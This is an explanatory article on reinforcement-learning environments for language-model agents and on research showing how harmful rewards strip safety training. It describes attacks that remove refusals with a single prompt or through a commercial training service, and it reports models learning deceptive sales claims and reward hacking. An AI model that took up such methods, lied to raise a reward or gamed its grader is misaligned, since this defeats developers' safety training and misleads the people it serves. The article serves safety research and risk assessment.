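# Training environments for language-model agents and the risk of tuning them toward harmful actions

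## What a training environment is and how it changes a model

A language model produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools such as a browser, a terminal or an email account, so that it can act, read the result and act again. To improve the agent through reinforcement learning (RL), they have it practise in a training environment, which consists of a set of tasks, a simulated or real setting with tools, and a reward function, or grader, that gives each attempt a numerical score. Software then adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine what it writes) to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

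Developers build most environments to teach models useful work, such as repairing software or filling in spreadsheets. They also give models safety training, which teaches them to refuse harmful requests and avoid harmful actions. Both kinds of training change the same parameters, so training a model to score higher in an environment can undo part of its safety training. If a harmful action raises the score, training in that environment also makes the action more likely.

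### The parts of an environment

*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is a simulated online shop. Its tasks are 12,087 shopping requests, which crowdworkers wrote for products copied from Amazon. One request is for black-and-blue sneakers that suit rainy weather, have a soft sole and cost less than 90 dollars.

The setting has a state, which is its condition at a given moment. In WebShop, the state is the page in front of the agent, which can be a search page, a list of results, a product page or a page of product details. The agent's two tools are typing a search query and pressing a button on the page. Every environment also needs a stopping rule, and in WebShop the attempt ends when the agent presses "Buy".

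Then the grader computes a reward between 0 and 1:

reward = type match × (attributes matched + options matched + 1 if the price is within the limit) / (attributes requested + options requested + 1)

The sneaker request contains two attributes (waterproof, soft sole), one option (the colour) and a price limit, so the denominator is 4. An agent that buys a suitable pair in the wrong colour earns 3/4. Without the type factor, an agent asked to buy butter could score well by buying plant-based meat, because both can be cruelty-free, free of genetically modified ingredients and sold in packs of two. Anything the formula leaves out, such as delivery time, doesn't affect the reward, so training doesn't teach the agent to consider it.

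An agent can apply what it learns in a simulated shop to real ones. Yao and colleagues tested agents trained in the WebShop simulation on amazon.com and ebay.com and found performance similar to that in the simulation.

In a typical coding environment, the task is to fix a fault in a program, the tools are a terminal and a file editor, and the grader runs a set of tests. Many environments stop an attempt after a fixed number of turns. Lee (2026) points out in *The Training Grounds*, a taxonomy of environments, that an agent can develop quite different skills with a limit of 5 turns than with a limit of 600.

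### Rules and judges

WebShop's grader is a rule, a short program that always gives the same purchase the same score. Nobody can write such a rule for many other tasks, such as replying considerately to a complaint, so developers have a second model read and rate each attempt. This can be a general language model with a list of criteria (a model as judge) or a reward model, which is trained on examples of better and worse answers.

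In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) used both kinds to train a reasoning model. For mathematics, a rule compared the final answer with the known solution, and for programming, software ran the model's code against test cases. For general questions, the company trained one reward model to rate helpfulness, using 66,000 pairs of answers, and another to rate safety, using 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. It did not use reward models for mathematics and code because it had seen them lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the environment instead of doing the intended task. Even for general questions, it used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer use also risked reward hacking.

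Grading by rules is still open to reward hacking. For a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain gathered the views of 18 people at AI developers and at companies that build environments, and the quality they most consistently asked for was resistance to reward hacking. One of them described coding tasks in which a model can look up later versions of the program that already contain the fix. If the model copies that fix, it passes the tests and satisfies the rule without solving the problem itself. A rule covers only what somebody thought to check, whereas a judge can consider more of what matters but is easier to sway with fine phrasing, so a model can learn to write what the judge likes.

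### One cycle of reinforcement learning

The method in most of the experiments on this subject is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). One cycle has four stages:

1. The environment draws a task.
2. The model makes a group of attempts at that same task. Each complete attempt, with its tool calls, is a rollout. DeepSeek-R1's developers used 16 per question.
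3. The grader gives each attempt a reward.
4. The training software converts the rewards into advantages and updates the model.

The advantage of attempt i, in a group of G attempts with rewards r_1 to r_G, is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where "std" is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. So the advantage states how far an attempt lies above or below its group's average, in standard deviations. The update makes the text of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the text of attempts with a negative advantage less likely. In the basic version every word of an attempt gets the same advantage. If a sales talk opens with a polite greeting and continues with a lie, a high reward strengthens both, and only over many groups does it emerge which of the two went with the reward.

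Two further terms restrain training: one limits how much a single update can change the probability of an attempt, and the other penalizes distance from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek-AI replaced the reference copy with the newest version of the model every 400 steps, so its penalty slowed the model's drift from its starting point but did not limit the total drift.

Because GRPO compares attempts only with each other, the model learns nothing from a group in which all attempts fail or all succeed. That is why several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that a model solves at least 2 or 3% of the time. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages in groups where nearly all attempts are right or nearly all are wrong. For example, if eight of 16 attempts succeed, with a reward of 1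 for success and 0 for failure, each success has an advantage of 1. If only one succeeds, its advantage is about 3.9, whether it solved the task properly or cheated.

Supervised fine-tuning, the main alternative, trains a model to imitate good answers that somebody has written or chosen. *DeepSeekMath* describes both supervised fine-tuning and GRPO with one formula, in which they differ in the source of the text and its weight. Supervised fine-tuning uses text from outside the model and gives every example a weight of 1, while GRPO uses the model's own text and weights it by the advantage, which can be negative.

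Supervised fine-tuning requires written examples of the desired behaviour, whereas RL requires only a way to score it. DeepSeek-AI trained a first version of its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by rewarding correct final answers and proper format, without giving it worked solutions to copy. During training, its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and it began to check and revise its own reasoning. An environment can therefore bring out strategies that its builder never wrote down, which makes RL attractive but also accounts for much of its danger.

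### A shop assistant that learns to lie

Suppose a company trains a sales agent on simulated customers, and the reward is the number of items sold. The agent makes four attempts to sell the same product. In one, it falsely claims the product has a certain feature and sells eight items. In the other three, it is honest and sells two, one and one.

The mean is 3. The squared distances from it are 25, 1, 4 and 4, which average 8.5, so the standard deviation is about 2.92. (Some software divides by three here instead of four, which shrinks the advantages a little and leaves their signs alone.) Now keep the four attempts and change only the grader, so that any false claim about the product brings the reward down to zero:

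| Attempt | Items sold | Advantage when the reward is sales | Reward when a false claim scores zero | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invents a feature | 8 | 1.71 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Honest, good pitch | 2 | −0.34 | 2 | 1.41 |
| Honest, weak pitch | 1 | −0.69 | 1 | 0 |
| Honest, weak pitch | 1 | −0.69 | 1 | 0 |

When sales are the reward, the update makes lying more likely. It also makes the good honest pitch less likely, even though that pitch sold twice as much as the other honest ones, because the lie sold enough to raise the average above it. The second grader reverses both effects with the same model, product and customers.

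A small penalty for lying has very little effect. If a false claim loses three points, the lying attempt still earns 5, and its advantage falls only from 1.71 to 1.68. With a six-point penalty, the lie and the good honest pitch tie, and the update strengthens both equally. Detection matters as much as the size of the penalty. If the grader scores every lie it catches at zero but catches only half, the advantage of lying in this group still averages about +0.15. The grader has to catch roughly 55% of lies before the average turns negative.

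El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, ran something close to this experiment. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches for real electronics products, with instructions to stay truthful. Twenty simulated customers, all played by another language model, compared two pitches at a time. El and Zou used rejection fine-tuning rather than GRPO, which meant keeping the pitch that most customers preferred and training the model to imitate it. In a second version, they also trained the model to predict the customers' comments. A judge model then looked for claims that misrepresented the product.

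Such claims became more frequent in all four combinations of model and method, though they stayed rare. For Qwen the rate went from 0.91% of pitches to 1.43% with rejection fine-tuning and 1.27% with the comments added. For Llama it went from 2.28% to 2.41% with rejection fine-tuning and 2.60% with the comments added. The abstract reports a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but in the paper's results these figures come from different methods. Llama's sales gain came with rejection fine-tuning, and its rise in deception came with the comments added.

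The deception does not obviously explain the sales. Qwen had the largest relative rise in misrepresentation, 57%, but its win rate against the untrained version improved by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Llama's win rate with rejection fine-tuning rose by 6.3 percentage points, while its misrepresentation rose by only about 6%. The experiment supports the modest claim that training on customers' choices can raise the rate of false statements even when nobody asks for them. It is weaker evidence that lying increased sales, as it does in the invented shop.

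### When a test becomes a training environment

A test for agents has the same parts as a training environment: tasks, a setting with tools, and a scoring rule. The only difference is that a tester reports the score, while a trainer uses it to update the model. Prime Intellect's *Overview* of its public collection of environments says that RL environments and agent evaluations are "basically the same thing". Yao and colleagues used WebShop for both purposes from the start. Hugging Face's *Environments*, a catalogue of open environments, includes a wrapper that lets developers run the tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, through the same interface as training environments.

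A test can teach a model whatever it measures if it meets three conditions. Scoring must be automatic, because training needs many thousands of scores. The setting must return to its starting point for each new attempt. The model must also succeed sometimes, or all attempts in a group will get the same score, leaving no difference to learn from. Benchmarks that measure how often agents carry out harmful tasks can meet these conditions too. Their harm score can then be used as a reward to train a model toward harm, or with its sign reversed to train the model against it.

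### Who builds environments

Barber and Denain describe a market with several kinds of supplier. Specialized start-ups build almost nothing but environments. Data contractors such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, which used to sell mainly human-labelled data, now sell environments too. AI developers have their own teams, partly to keep their training priorities confidential, and software companies are natural partners for building environments around their own products. Interviewees mostly put the price of a single task at 200 to 2,000 dollars, and one mentioned about 300,000 dollars for a faithful replica of a product as complex as Slack. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as shared ones. Much of this trade is private, so outsiders know about it largely through interviews like these, and most of the people interviewed have products to sell or information to protect.

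The open collections are easier to inspect. Prime Intellect's *Environment Hub* offers sets of tasks made by its users, and Lee counted more than 500 contributed environments there in March 2026. NVIDIA added more than 70 environments to NeMo Gym, its library for testing and training agents, in a release on 4 June 2026. Four days later, Hugging Face announced in *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL* (2026) that a committee would now coordinate OpenEnv, a shared standard for environments. NVIDIA, Prime Intellect and Mercor have seats on the committee, so some firms that sell environments or training tools also help run the standard.

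Training environments vary a great deal in quality. Lee cites a system that generates new ones automatically for about 4 dollars each, and argues that sound graders are now the scarce resource. The OpenEnv catalogue lists an environment with a deliberately exploitable reward. The reward peaks when an answer contains eight marked claims, and hidden checks record whether a model has learnt to game the format. Researchers can use this environment to study reward hacking, but using it for ordinary training would teach a model to exploit the reward.

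### Three routes to harm

In harmful reinforcement learning (RL), somebody deliberately builds a grader that gives harmful answers or actions the higher score. They don't need to possess the model, because some companies sell RL as a service and train a model on their own machines using an environment the customer supplies. *Bait* (Huang, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the customer picks the tasks and assigns the rewards, while the company runs the attempts and updates the model's parameters. The customer can therefore determine the direction in which the parameters move without changing them directly. Huang and colleagues carried out an attack of this kind on a commercial service.

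Dual-use skills are a different problem because they can cause harm even when the grader is flawless. For example, an environment might train an agent to find weaknesses in programs, with a grader that confirms each weakness is real. Defenders repairing a program and attackers breaking into it both need this skill. Adjusting the reward can't separate the two uses as long as both depend on finding the weakness. Protection then has to come from elsewhere, such as the model's refusals or limits on who may use it.

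Finally, a model can be tuned toward harmful actions by accident. A flawed grader can reward a harmful shortcut, as the sales count did in the shop. Training might also weaken safety even when the grader has no flaws. If every task in an environment is harmless, completing the task is always right and refusing always scores zero. A model that trains there for long could become less ready to refuse, though experiments are needed to show whether and how far this happens.

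Huang and colleagues consider two threats: a customer may deliberately build a harmful reward, or may supply tasks and rewards that happen to damage the model's safety training. The update is identical in either case. A training company that sees only the tasks and reward values, and cares about the motive, has to infer it and cannot always tell accident from intent.

### How researchers measure the damage

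Experiments on these routes mostly report one or more of three measures. The harmful score is a judge model's rating of how harmful a model's written answers are, averaged over a set of test requests. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model declines. The attack success rate, for agents, is the share of harmful tasks that the agent completes in a test. (Studies of trick prompts often use the same name for the share of prompts that draw out a harmful answer, so the definition needs checking in each paper.)

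The three can change independently. An agent given 100 harmful tasks might refuse 40, attempt 60 and complete 15, for a refusal rate of 40% and an attack success rate of 15%. Training that only made it more skilful could double the attack success rate without changing the refusal rate. If training only removed its refusals, it would attempt many more tasks but perhaps complete few more if it lacked skill. The refusal rate on harmful tasks also needs to be compared with the rate on harmless ones, because a model that refuses everything would score 100% on the harmful tasks.

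The harmful score captures differences that a count of refusals misses, such as when an answer sounds compliant but contains nothing usable. But the judge's errors affect the score. Huang and colleagues use Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, as their judge, and a different judge with a different scale could score the same answers differently. Harmful scores are therefore most informative within one study, where the same judge has rated the model before and after training.

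## Experiments that reward harmful answers on purpose

Supervised fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can undo a model's safety training. The attacker collects harmful questions, pairs each with a harmful answer and trains the model to imitate the answers. Harmful reinforcement learning (RL) needs only the questions and a grader that gives harmful answers higher scores. Since 2025, several research groups have tested whether harmful RL removes refusals more thoroughly than supervised fine-tuning does, and whether it leaves the model capable enough to be useful to an attacker.

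### Harmful RL against supervised fine-tuning

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) took up the question partly because OpenAI had used RL to test how harmful its gpt-oss models could become. Their paper, *TokenBuncher*, mainly proposes a defence, but it first compares the two attacks on Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral-8B (the final number in each name gives the parameters in billions). Both attacks used the same 4,000 unsafe questions and similar computing time, less than an hour per model on two data-centre processors.

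In the RL runs, the reward came from a classifier, a small model that reads a question and its answer and scores how harmful the answer is. In the supervised runs, the models imitated answers that came with the questions. Feng and colleagues repeated the supervised training at three learning rates, which set how much each step changes the parameters. This reduces the risk of comparing RL with badly tuned supervised training.

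They then put harmful questions from two test sets, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, to each model, and a separate judge model classed every answer as safe or unsafe. For general ability they used tests of mathematics and knowledge. They also wrote a test called WMDP-evil, which takes specialist questions from an existing benchmark and makes the malicious purpose explicit. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, in percent:

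| Training | Unsafe answers, HarmBench | Unsafe answers, StrongREJECT | School mathematics | General knowledge | WMDP-evil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.75 | 5.75 | 89.40 | 57.24 | 14.96 |
| Supervised, low rate | 22.75 | 30.03 | 87.60 | 57.06 | 30.35 |
| Supervised, middle rate | 38.25 | 65.50 | 33.20 | 49.58 | 52.08 |
| Supervised, high rate | 44.00 | 68.05 | 49.40 | 45.77 | 11.80 |
| Harmful RL | 45.00 | 78.59 | 89.20 | 57.10 | 65.34 |

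On HarmBench, RL beat the most aggressive supervised run by one percentage point, or four questions out of 400. Its lead on StrongREJECT was larger, but the main difference was in mathematics, where the aggressive supervised run lowered the model's score by 40 points and RL barely lowered it. Gentle supervised training also preserved the model's mathematical ability, but the model still refused far more often.

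Feng and colleagues describe this as a strict trade-off for supervised fine-tuning, but their results for Ministral-8B are less clear-cut. Even the gentlest supervised run raised the model's rate of unsafe answers on HarmBench from 21.50% to 42.75%. Its score on school mathematics rose slightly, but it lost about three points on a harder mathematics test and four on general knowledge. RL raised the unsafe rate more, to 56.50%, and preserved more of the model's general ability.

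Much of the rise on WMDP-evil, from 15% to 65%, may come from the model no longer refusing questions it could already answer, rather than from harmful RL teaching it dangerous knowledge. A model that refuses a question can't get it right. The nearly unchanged scores in mathematics and general knowledge fit this explanation. The paper reports a 50.1% advantage for RL over supervised fine-tuning on this test. Against the best supervised version of each model, the advantage ranges from 18% to 68%.

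In *HarmRLVR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) needed much less material, attacking five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families with only 64 harmful prompts. The "VR" in the title stands for "verifiable rewards", which usually means rewards based on something a program can check, such as the answer to a sum. But here the grader was another language model, which rated each answer on five levels from refusal to full compliance.

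A different model, GPT-4o-mini, then scored the answers from 1 to 5. Liu and colleagues define the attack success rate as the share of answers with the top score, so it measures the text a model writes, not the tasks an agent completes. The average rate over the five models and two test sets was about 9% before training, 85% after supervised fine-tuning on the same 64 prompts, and 96% after RL. The best of four trick-prompt methods, which don't change the model's parameters, reached 70% on Llama-3-8B, compared with 97% for RL.

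According to the abstract, RL preserves general capabilities, and this was true for four of the five models. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, whose average accuracy on three ordinary tests fell from 81.00% to 75.32%. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the scores of the two Llama models by 12 and 14 points, but the other three lost practically nothing, and the DeepSeek model gained eight points from either method. The damage from supervised fine-tuning therefore seems to depend on the model, and perhaps also on the quality of the answers that the attacker has it imitate.

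### Training on a single prompt

In *GRP-Obliteration*, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) attacked 15 models from six families, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, by training them on only one prompt. The prompt asked for a piece of fake news and came without a sample answer. Another language model rated each answer for how closely it followed the request, how harmful it was and how detailed it was. Off-topic answers received little reward, however harmful they were.

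They compared this training with Abliteration and TwinBreak, two methods that locate the parts of a model involved in refusing and disable them directly. Neither uses supervised fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't test whether RL beats it. They scored each method by multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answered by the share of its general ability that remained. On average, training on a single prompt scored 79% and training on a larger set of prompts scored 81%, compared with 69% for Abliteration and 58% for TwinBreak. TwinBreak's average covers fewer models because its code doesn't support the Ministral and GPT-OSS families.

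After this training, GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, answered 93% of the requests in the Sorry-Bench test, up from 13% before. The test covers 44 categories of request, from terrorism and malware to legal advice that a model isn't qualified to give, and the trained model answered at least 60% in every category. Microsoft (2026) stressed in its own account of the work that the model became more permissive about kinds of harm that the training never touched.

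The individual results for GPT-OSS-20B are more mixed than the averages. Abliteration drew out more harmful answers on three of the five safety tests. Single-prompt training also lowered the model's score for following precise instructions from 0.69 to 0.59. Of its other five ability scores, four rose by one to seven points and one fell by two. The drop in instruction following may be a small loss for a chatbot, but it could matter more for an agent, which has to follow instructions over many steps.

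### Why refusals disappear while ability survives

Part of the explanation is that group relative policy optimization (GRPO) compares each attempt's reward with the average of its group, then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. If three of four attempts at a harmful request are refusals with a reward of 0, and the fourth is a hesitant, partial answer with a reward of 0.1, the partial answer has an advantage of 1.73. It would have the same advantage with a reward of 1, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. The update therefore strengthens a partial answer as much as it would strengthen full compliance. Later groups contain more harmful answers, some more detailed than others, and the grader can give the highest rewards to the most harmful ones.

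This explains the loss of refusals but not why the model keeps its other abilities. For that, the papers offer a conjecture with some supporting measurements. Liu and colleagues argue that supervised fine-tuning forces a model to reproduce a small number of texts it didn't write, so it picks up their style and overfits to them. RL selects among texts that the model already tends to write, which should disturb the rest of its behaviour less.

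They used KL divergence to measure how far each attack had moved the model's word probabilities from those of the original. On ordinary tasks, the divergence was 0.13 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.02 after RL. On harmful prompts, it was 0.18 and 0.03. RL removed more refusals while changing the probabilities much less overall.

That fits the conjecture but doesn't establish it. The answers for the supervised runs came from a different model, so the comparison changed both the training method and the source of the answers. Training a model to imitate its own harmful answers would help separate the two effects. The grader may also preserve the model's ability to some extent. If a judge rewards relevant detail, as the one in *GRP-Obliteration* did, a model that can no longer write coherently gets a lower reward.

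To look for changes inside the model, Russinovich and colleagues asked Gemma3-12B to rate the harmfulness of 100 requests from 0 to 9, before and after single-prompt training. The average rating fell from 7.97 to 5.96, and 93% of the requests got a lower rating. They take this as a sign that training changed a general notion of harm within the model. But the rating is also one of the model's answers, so training that only made its answers more permissive could lower it too.

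Their other test avoids this problem by using internal activations, the numbers a model computes to produce its next word. Earlier research had found that a few directions in these activations separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and that removing them suppresses refusal. Russinovich and colleagues estimated these directions in Gemma2-9B before and after single-prompt training. On 42 harmful prompts, removing the original directions cut refusals from 100% to 28.6%, while removing the directions estimated after training cut refusals only to 61.9%. Training had apparently changed the model's internal mechanism for refusing without erasing it, although results from 42 prompts and one model are weak evidence for a general account.

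Russinovich and colleagues suggest that refusal in a text model works rather like a switch, and that flipping it exposes abilities from the model's original training all at once. They contrast this with an image generator that they trained to produce sexual images. Its rate of harmful output in that category rose from 56% to nearly 90%, but the increases in violent and disturbing images were smaller and less consistent. The image model may never have learnt some of those concepts well, or its safety training may have partly suppressed them. The switch comparison fits the results reasonably well, but the researchers did not test this explanation of the difference between the two models.

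Training that rewards harmful answers seems hard to reverse. Liu and colleagues took a Llama-3-8B that they had already attacked and reversed the grader, so that refusals of the same 64 prompts now earned the highest reward. The attack success rate hardly changed, going from 96.86% to 96.48%, while accuracy on ordinary tests fell from 80.93% to 52.90%. The same reversed grader worked well on a DeepSeek model that they had not attacked, cutting its attack success rate from 29.05% to 0.36%. One possible reason is that GRPO can only strengthen responses the model already produces during training, and the attacked model hardly ever refused. That would explain why the attack success rate stayed high, but not why accuracy fell so much.

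### An attack through a commercial service

In all these experiments the researchers had the model's parameters on their own machines. Huang and colleagues attacked a model through Tinker, a commercial service from the company Thinking Machines that trains models for its customers. The division of labour is the one already described for RL as a service:

| Step | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the task | Customer |
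| Generating the attempts | Provider |
| Giving each attempt a reward | Customer |
| Updating the model | Provider |
| Storing and running the finished model | Provider |

Neither party can alter the other's steps. After training, the customer sends questions to the finished model through the provider's interface. Because the provider's own computers produce the harmful answers, Huang and colleagues hold that the provider is liable for preventing misuse.

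For the attack, they supplied questions from BeaverTails, a public set of harmful requests, and a reward model that gave harmful answers the higher score. The service trained GPT-OSS-20B on these rewards. A judge model rated the answers before and after, and the paper gives the resulting harmful scores as percentages:

| Test set | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 5.34 | 53.00 |
| AdvBench | 0.17 | 67.69 |
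| HarmBench | 0.25 | 79.20 |

The smallest rise was on BeaverTails, the source of the training questions, so the damage extended beyond those questions. The model's written reasoning also changed, although the grader scored only final answers. In an example from the paper, the reasoning went from explaining why the model should refuse to planning how to comply.

The paper reports an average rise of 66.42 points, but this figure uses a starting average of 0.21, which covers only AdvBench and HarmBench. Including BeaverTails changes the result only slightly, raising the starting average to 1.92 and reducing the rise to 64.71. The abstract's claim that such training can "completely" subvert a model's safety is harder to reconcile with final scores between 53 and 79.

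Huang and colleagues say an attack can cost as little as 20 dollars. They give that figure for a different model, Inkling, and don't break it down, so it isn't the measured cost of the GPT-OSS-20B run. The order of magnitude is believable, since Feng and colleagues needed less than an hour on two processors for each of their smaller models. The Tinker experiment didn't include a test of general ability, and the claim that GPT-OSS-20B stays competent after harmful RL depends on *GRP-Obliteration*.

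GPT-OSS-20B is an open-weight model, so anyone with suitable hardware could already download it and train it without asking a provider. The attack shows that a customer without such hardware could have the work done through Tinker, and that Tinker's controls did not stop this run. The stakes would be higher with a proprietary model that customers can train but not download. Feng and colleagues name OpenAI and Amazon among the companies that offer RL as a service, but we can't infer anything about either company's controls from the attack by Huang and colleagues.

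A customer can also mix harmful tasks with harmless ones. Huang and colleagues simulated this on their own machines, drawing one task in five from a harmful environment and the rest from a harmless card game that tests arithmetic. The harmful score of a 3-billion-parameter model rose from 6.75 to 28.6, while its accuracy at the game reached 91.9%. When the harmless tasks came from WebShop or a household simulation, the harmful score ended near 60, but those runs used a smaller model and lasted longer, so the choice of harmless tasks may not explain the higher score. Harmless tasks evidently don't cancel out the harmful rewards, and they make a run look more like normal business.

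### Whether larger models resist better

Huang and colleagues conclude from the same simulation that larger models seem more robust to the attack. Without any defence, a 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL ended with a harmful score of 37.1, a 4-billion version with 13.9 and an 8-billion version with 11.2.

The paper doesn't give these three models' scores from before training, so we can't tell how much each one changed. If the 2-billion-parameter model was already more harmful at the start, RL didn't cause all of the gap. Also, only a fifth of the tasks were harmful, and with such a small share, the larger models may simply have been slower to stop refusing.

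Other experiments give little support to the idea that larger models better resist this kind of training. Feng and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B ended with similar rates on HarmBench, 45.75% and 45.00%, but the larger model's rate rose more because it had started lower. Russinovich and colleagues trained three models of 12, 14 and 20 billion parameters on two different sets of prompts, and average attack success rates ended between 78% and 87%. GPT-OSS-20B also became unsafe on Tinker, where all the tasks were harmful. These models differ in many ways besides size, but 20 billion parameters were not enough to keep a model safe.

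Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to larger or closed models. A stronger model might refuse more consistently, which would leave GRPO fewer harmful answers to reward. But if the training succeeded, a stronger model would also be more useful to an attacker.

### Harmful answers and harmful actions

Nearly all these scores come from language models that rate text. How much this matters depends on whether the judge is connected to the grader used in training. Liu and colleagues kept the two separate and had people check 50 of the judge's ratings. They gave the same mark in 43 cases and were within one point in 48. Feng and colleagues also used separate judges. In the simulation by Huang and colleagues, however, Qwen3-8B both gave the rewards and scored the finished models. Part of the rise in those scores could be due to the models learning what this judge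 counts as harmful, which is a form of reward hacking.

A judge may also count an answer as harmful because it agrees to help, even if it contains little useful information. StrongREJECT's scoring method gives such answers lower scores. Under each benchmark's own scoring, single-prompt training took GPT-OSS-20B from zero to 96% on HarmBench but only to 46% on StrongREJECT. The benchmarks contain different questions, which could also contribute to the gap. Still, a fair share of the answers counted as successful attacks may be of little practical help.

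The harmful tasks in these experiments were questions with written answers, even in the papers that refer to agents. None of the main results gives the share of harmful tasks that an agent completed with tools. WMDP-evil comes closest to measuring this because it checks whether answers are correct, but knowing the right answer is only part of carrying out a plan.

In one case, Huang and colleagues connected Inkling-Small, a smaller relative of Inkling, to a coding tool and asked it to attack a known flaw in a piece of software. The agent refused before harmful RL, but afterwards it produced attack code for a copy of the software that they had supplied. One case isn't enough to estimate a success rate, and breaking into a system in use would take more than writing attack code.

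## Developers' worst-case training for biological and cyber capability

Removing a model's refusals takes little effort, as the attacks with a single prompt showed, but it only exposes ability that the model already has. Attackers with a copy of an open-weight model can try to add skill too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists tuning a model to perform better in harmful applications alongside undoing its safety training. Before releasing a model's parameters, a developer needs to know how much skill such training could add, because it can't take the parameters back.

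Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, the larger relative of GPT-OSS-20B, in August 2025, OpenAI trained it as an attacker would, to estimate how dangerous the model could become. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this method, called malicious fine-tuning. Other developers of open-weight models had estimated the risk of misuse by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe prompts, which reveals little about a version that an attacker has retrained.

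### The assumed attacker

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who knows machine learning well, has strong RL infrastructure, can collect specialist data and can spend seven figures in dollars on computing. This attacker couldn't build a model as good as gpt-oss-120b from scratch but could give gpt-oss-120b a lot of further training. OpenAI simulated this attacker with the same RL software it uses for its own reasoning models.

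OpenAI's methods represent a far better equipped attacker than a customer who spends 20 dollars on a commercial training service. If those methods add little to the model's skill, someone with less experience probably won't add much more by similar means. But this assumption leaves out some cases raised by METR (2025), a research organisation that reviewed the method for OpenAI. For example, a biology start-up could retrain the model on a large scale and release its own version for others to build on. OpenAI treated such cases as out of scope.

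The first stage used harmful RL to bring refusals of unsafe prompts down to nearly 0%. The model kept its scores on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Wallace and colleagues also tested this anti-refusal version by itself in later experiments, so if a version with specialist training scores higher, the difference can't come from refusals.

### Biology with a web browser

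For the biology run, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on biology questions and let it search the web during each attempt. They allowed browsing because OpenAI had earlier found that it substantially raised scores on tests of biological risk. The run also included the anti-refusal training.

They compared the result with three open-weight models and with OpenAI o3, a closed model, in a version that doesn't refuse. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High" in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating known biological threats. The trained gpt-oss-120b compared with the other models as follows:

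| Test | Against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek-R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Lower | Within noise of all three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Lower | Significantly above all three |

The biggest change was on Gryphon Free Response. The released model had scored zero because it refused the questions, and training raised its score above the expert baseline of about 20%. The other tests consist mostly of questions that are harmless in themselves, so the released model seldom refused them and the first stage had less room to raise its scores. On ProtocolQA, which tests the ability to find errors in laboratory protocols, the model stayed below the expert baseline of 54%, even though OpenAI had added training data for this weakness.

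Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology improvement to the anti-refusal training and the browser. The run is therefore only modest evidence that RL taught the model biology. It does show that an attacker can raise a model's scores considerably by removing refusals and connecting it to a source of information, without teaching it much.

Although the abstract states that the trained model underperforms o3, the model did about as well as o3 on average in four further tests that OpenAI ran with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology. Its average on these tests was also about three to five points higher than that of DeepSeek-R1-0528 with a browser.

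Wallace and colleagues also examined whether OpenAI's filtering of the original training data had limited the model's performance in biology. OpenAI had roughly halved the text from several biology datasets for gpt-oss-120b, but not for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. After anti-refusal training, the two did about equally well on biology. Wallace and colleagues conclude that the filtering offered no easy protection, and that attackers may not gain much quickly by training the model on more biology text. But they also say that restoring the filtered documents might raise its scores further. They did not test this, so their only evidence is the comparison with o4-mini, and comparing two different models is a rough way to judge the effect of one dataset.

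### Capture-the-flag training

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the player gets past the security of a program or small system to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. These challenges are convenient for training because the grader only has to check whether the agent found the right flag. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b on 264 challenges at high-school, university and unclassified levels, with a terminal and a web browser as tools, and kept professional-level challenges for the final test.

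An agent with a browser can cheat by looking up published solutions to old challenges. Wallace and colleagues had o3 search for websites with solutions, then blocked those sites and any page that contained the flag. They saw no cheating through the browser during the experiment.

Scores on the professional challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. The tests also included five simulated computer networks, known as cyber ranges, in which an agent has to chain several steps to complete an attack. OpenAI classed four as easy and one as medium. No model, including o3, completed any of them without hints.

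Removing refusals and providing a browser had both helped in biology but did little for cyber capability. gpt-oss-120b never refused the cyber tests, so there were no refusals to remove. After training, the agent didn't try to use the browser in 74% of cases, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most failures came from losing time on slow commands, making mistakes with tools, overlooking hints or giving up on a promising approach too early, rather than from a lack of security knowledge. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively for general agent work before release, and Wallace and colleagues think this left little for specialised training to add.

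They also tried other methods, including supervised fine-tuning on successful attempts by a predecessor of o3 and having the model propose several next actions and pick the best. None of these methods added more than four percentage points.

An attacker can also simply let the agent try again. To estimate how far that would go, Wallace and colleagues fitted this curve to the results:

pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

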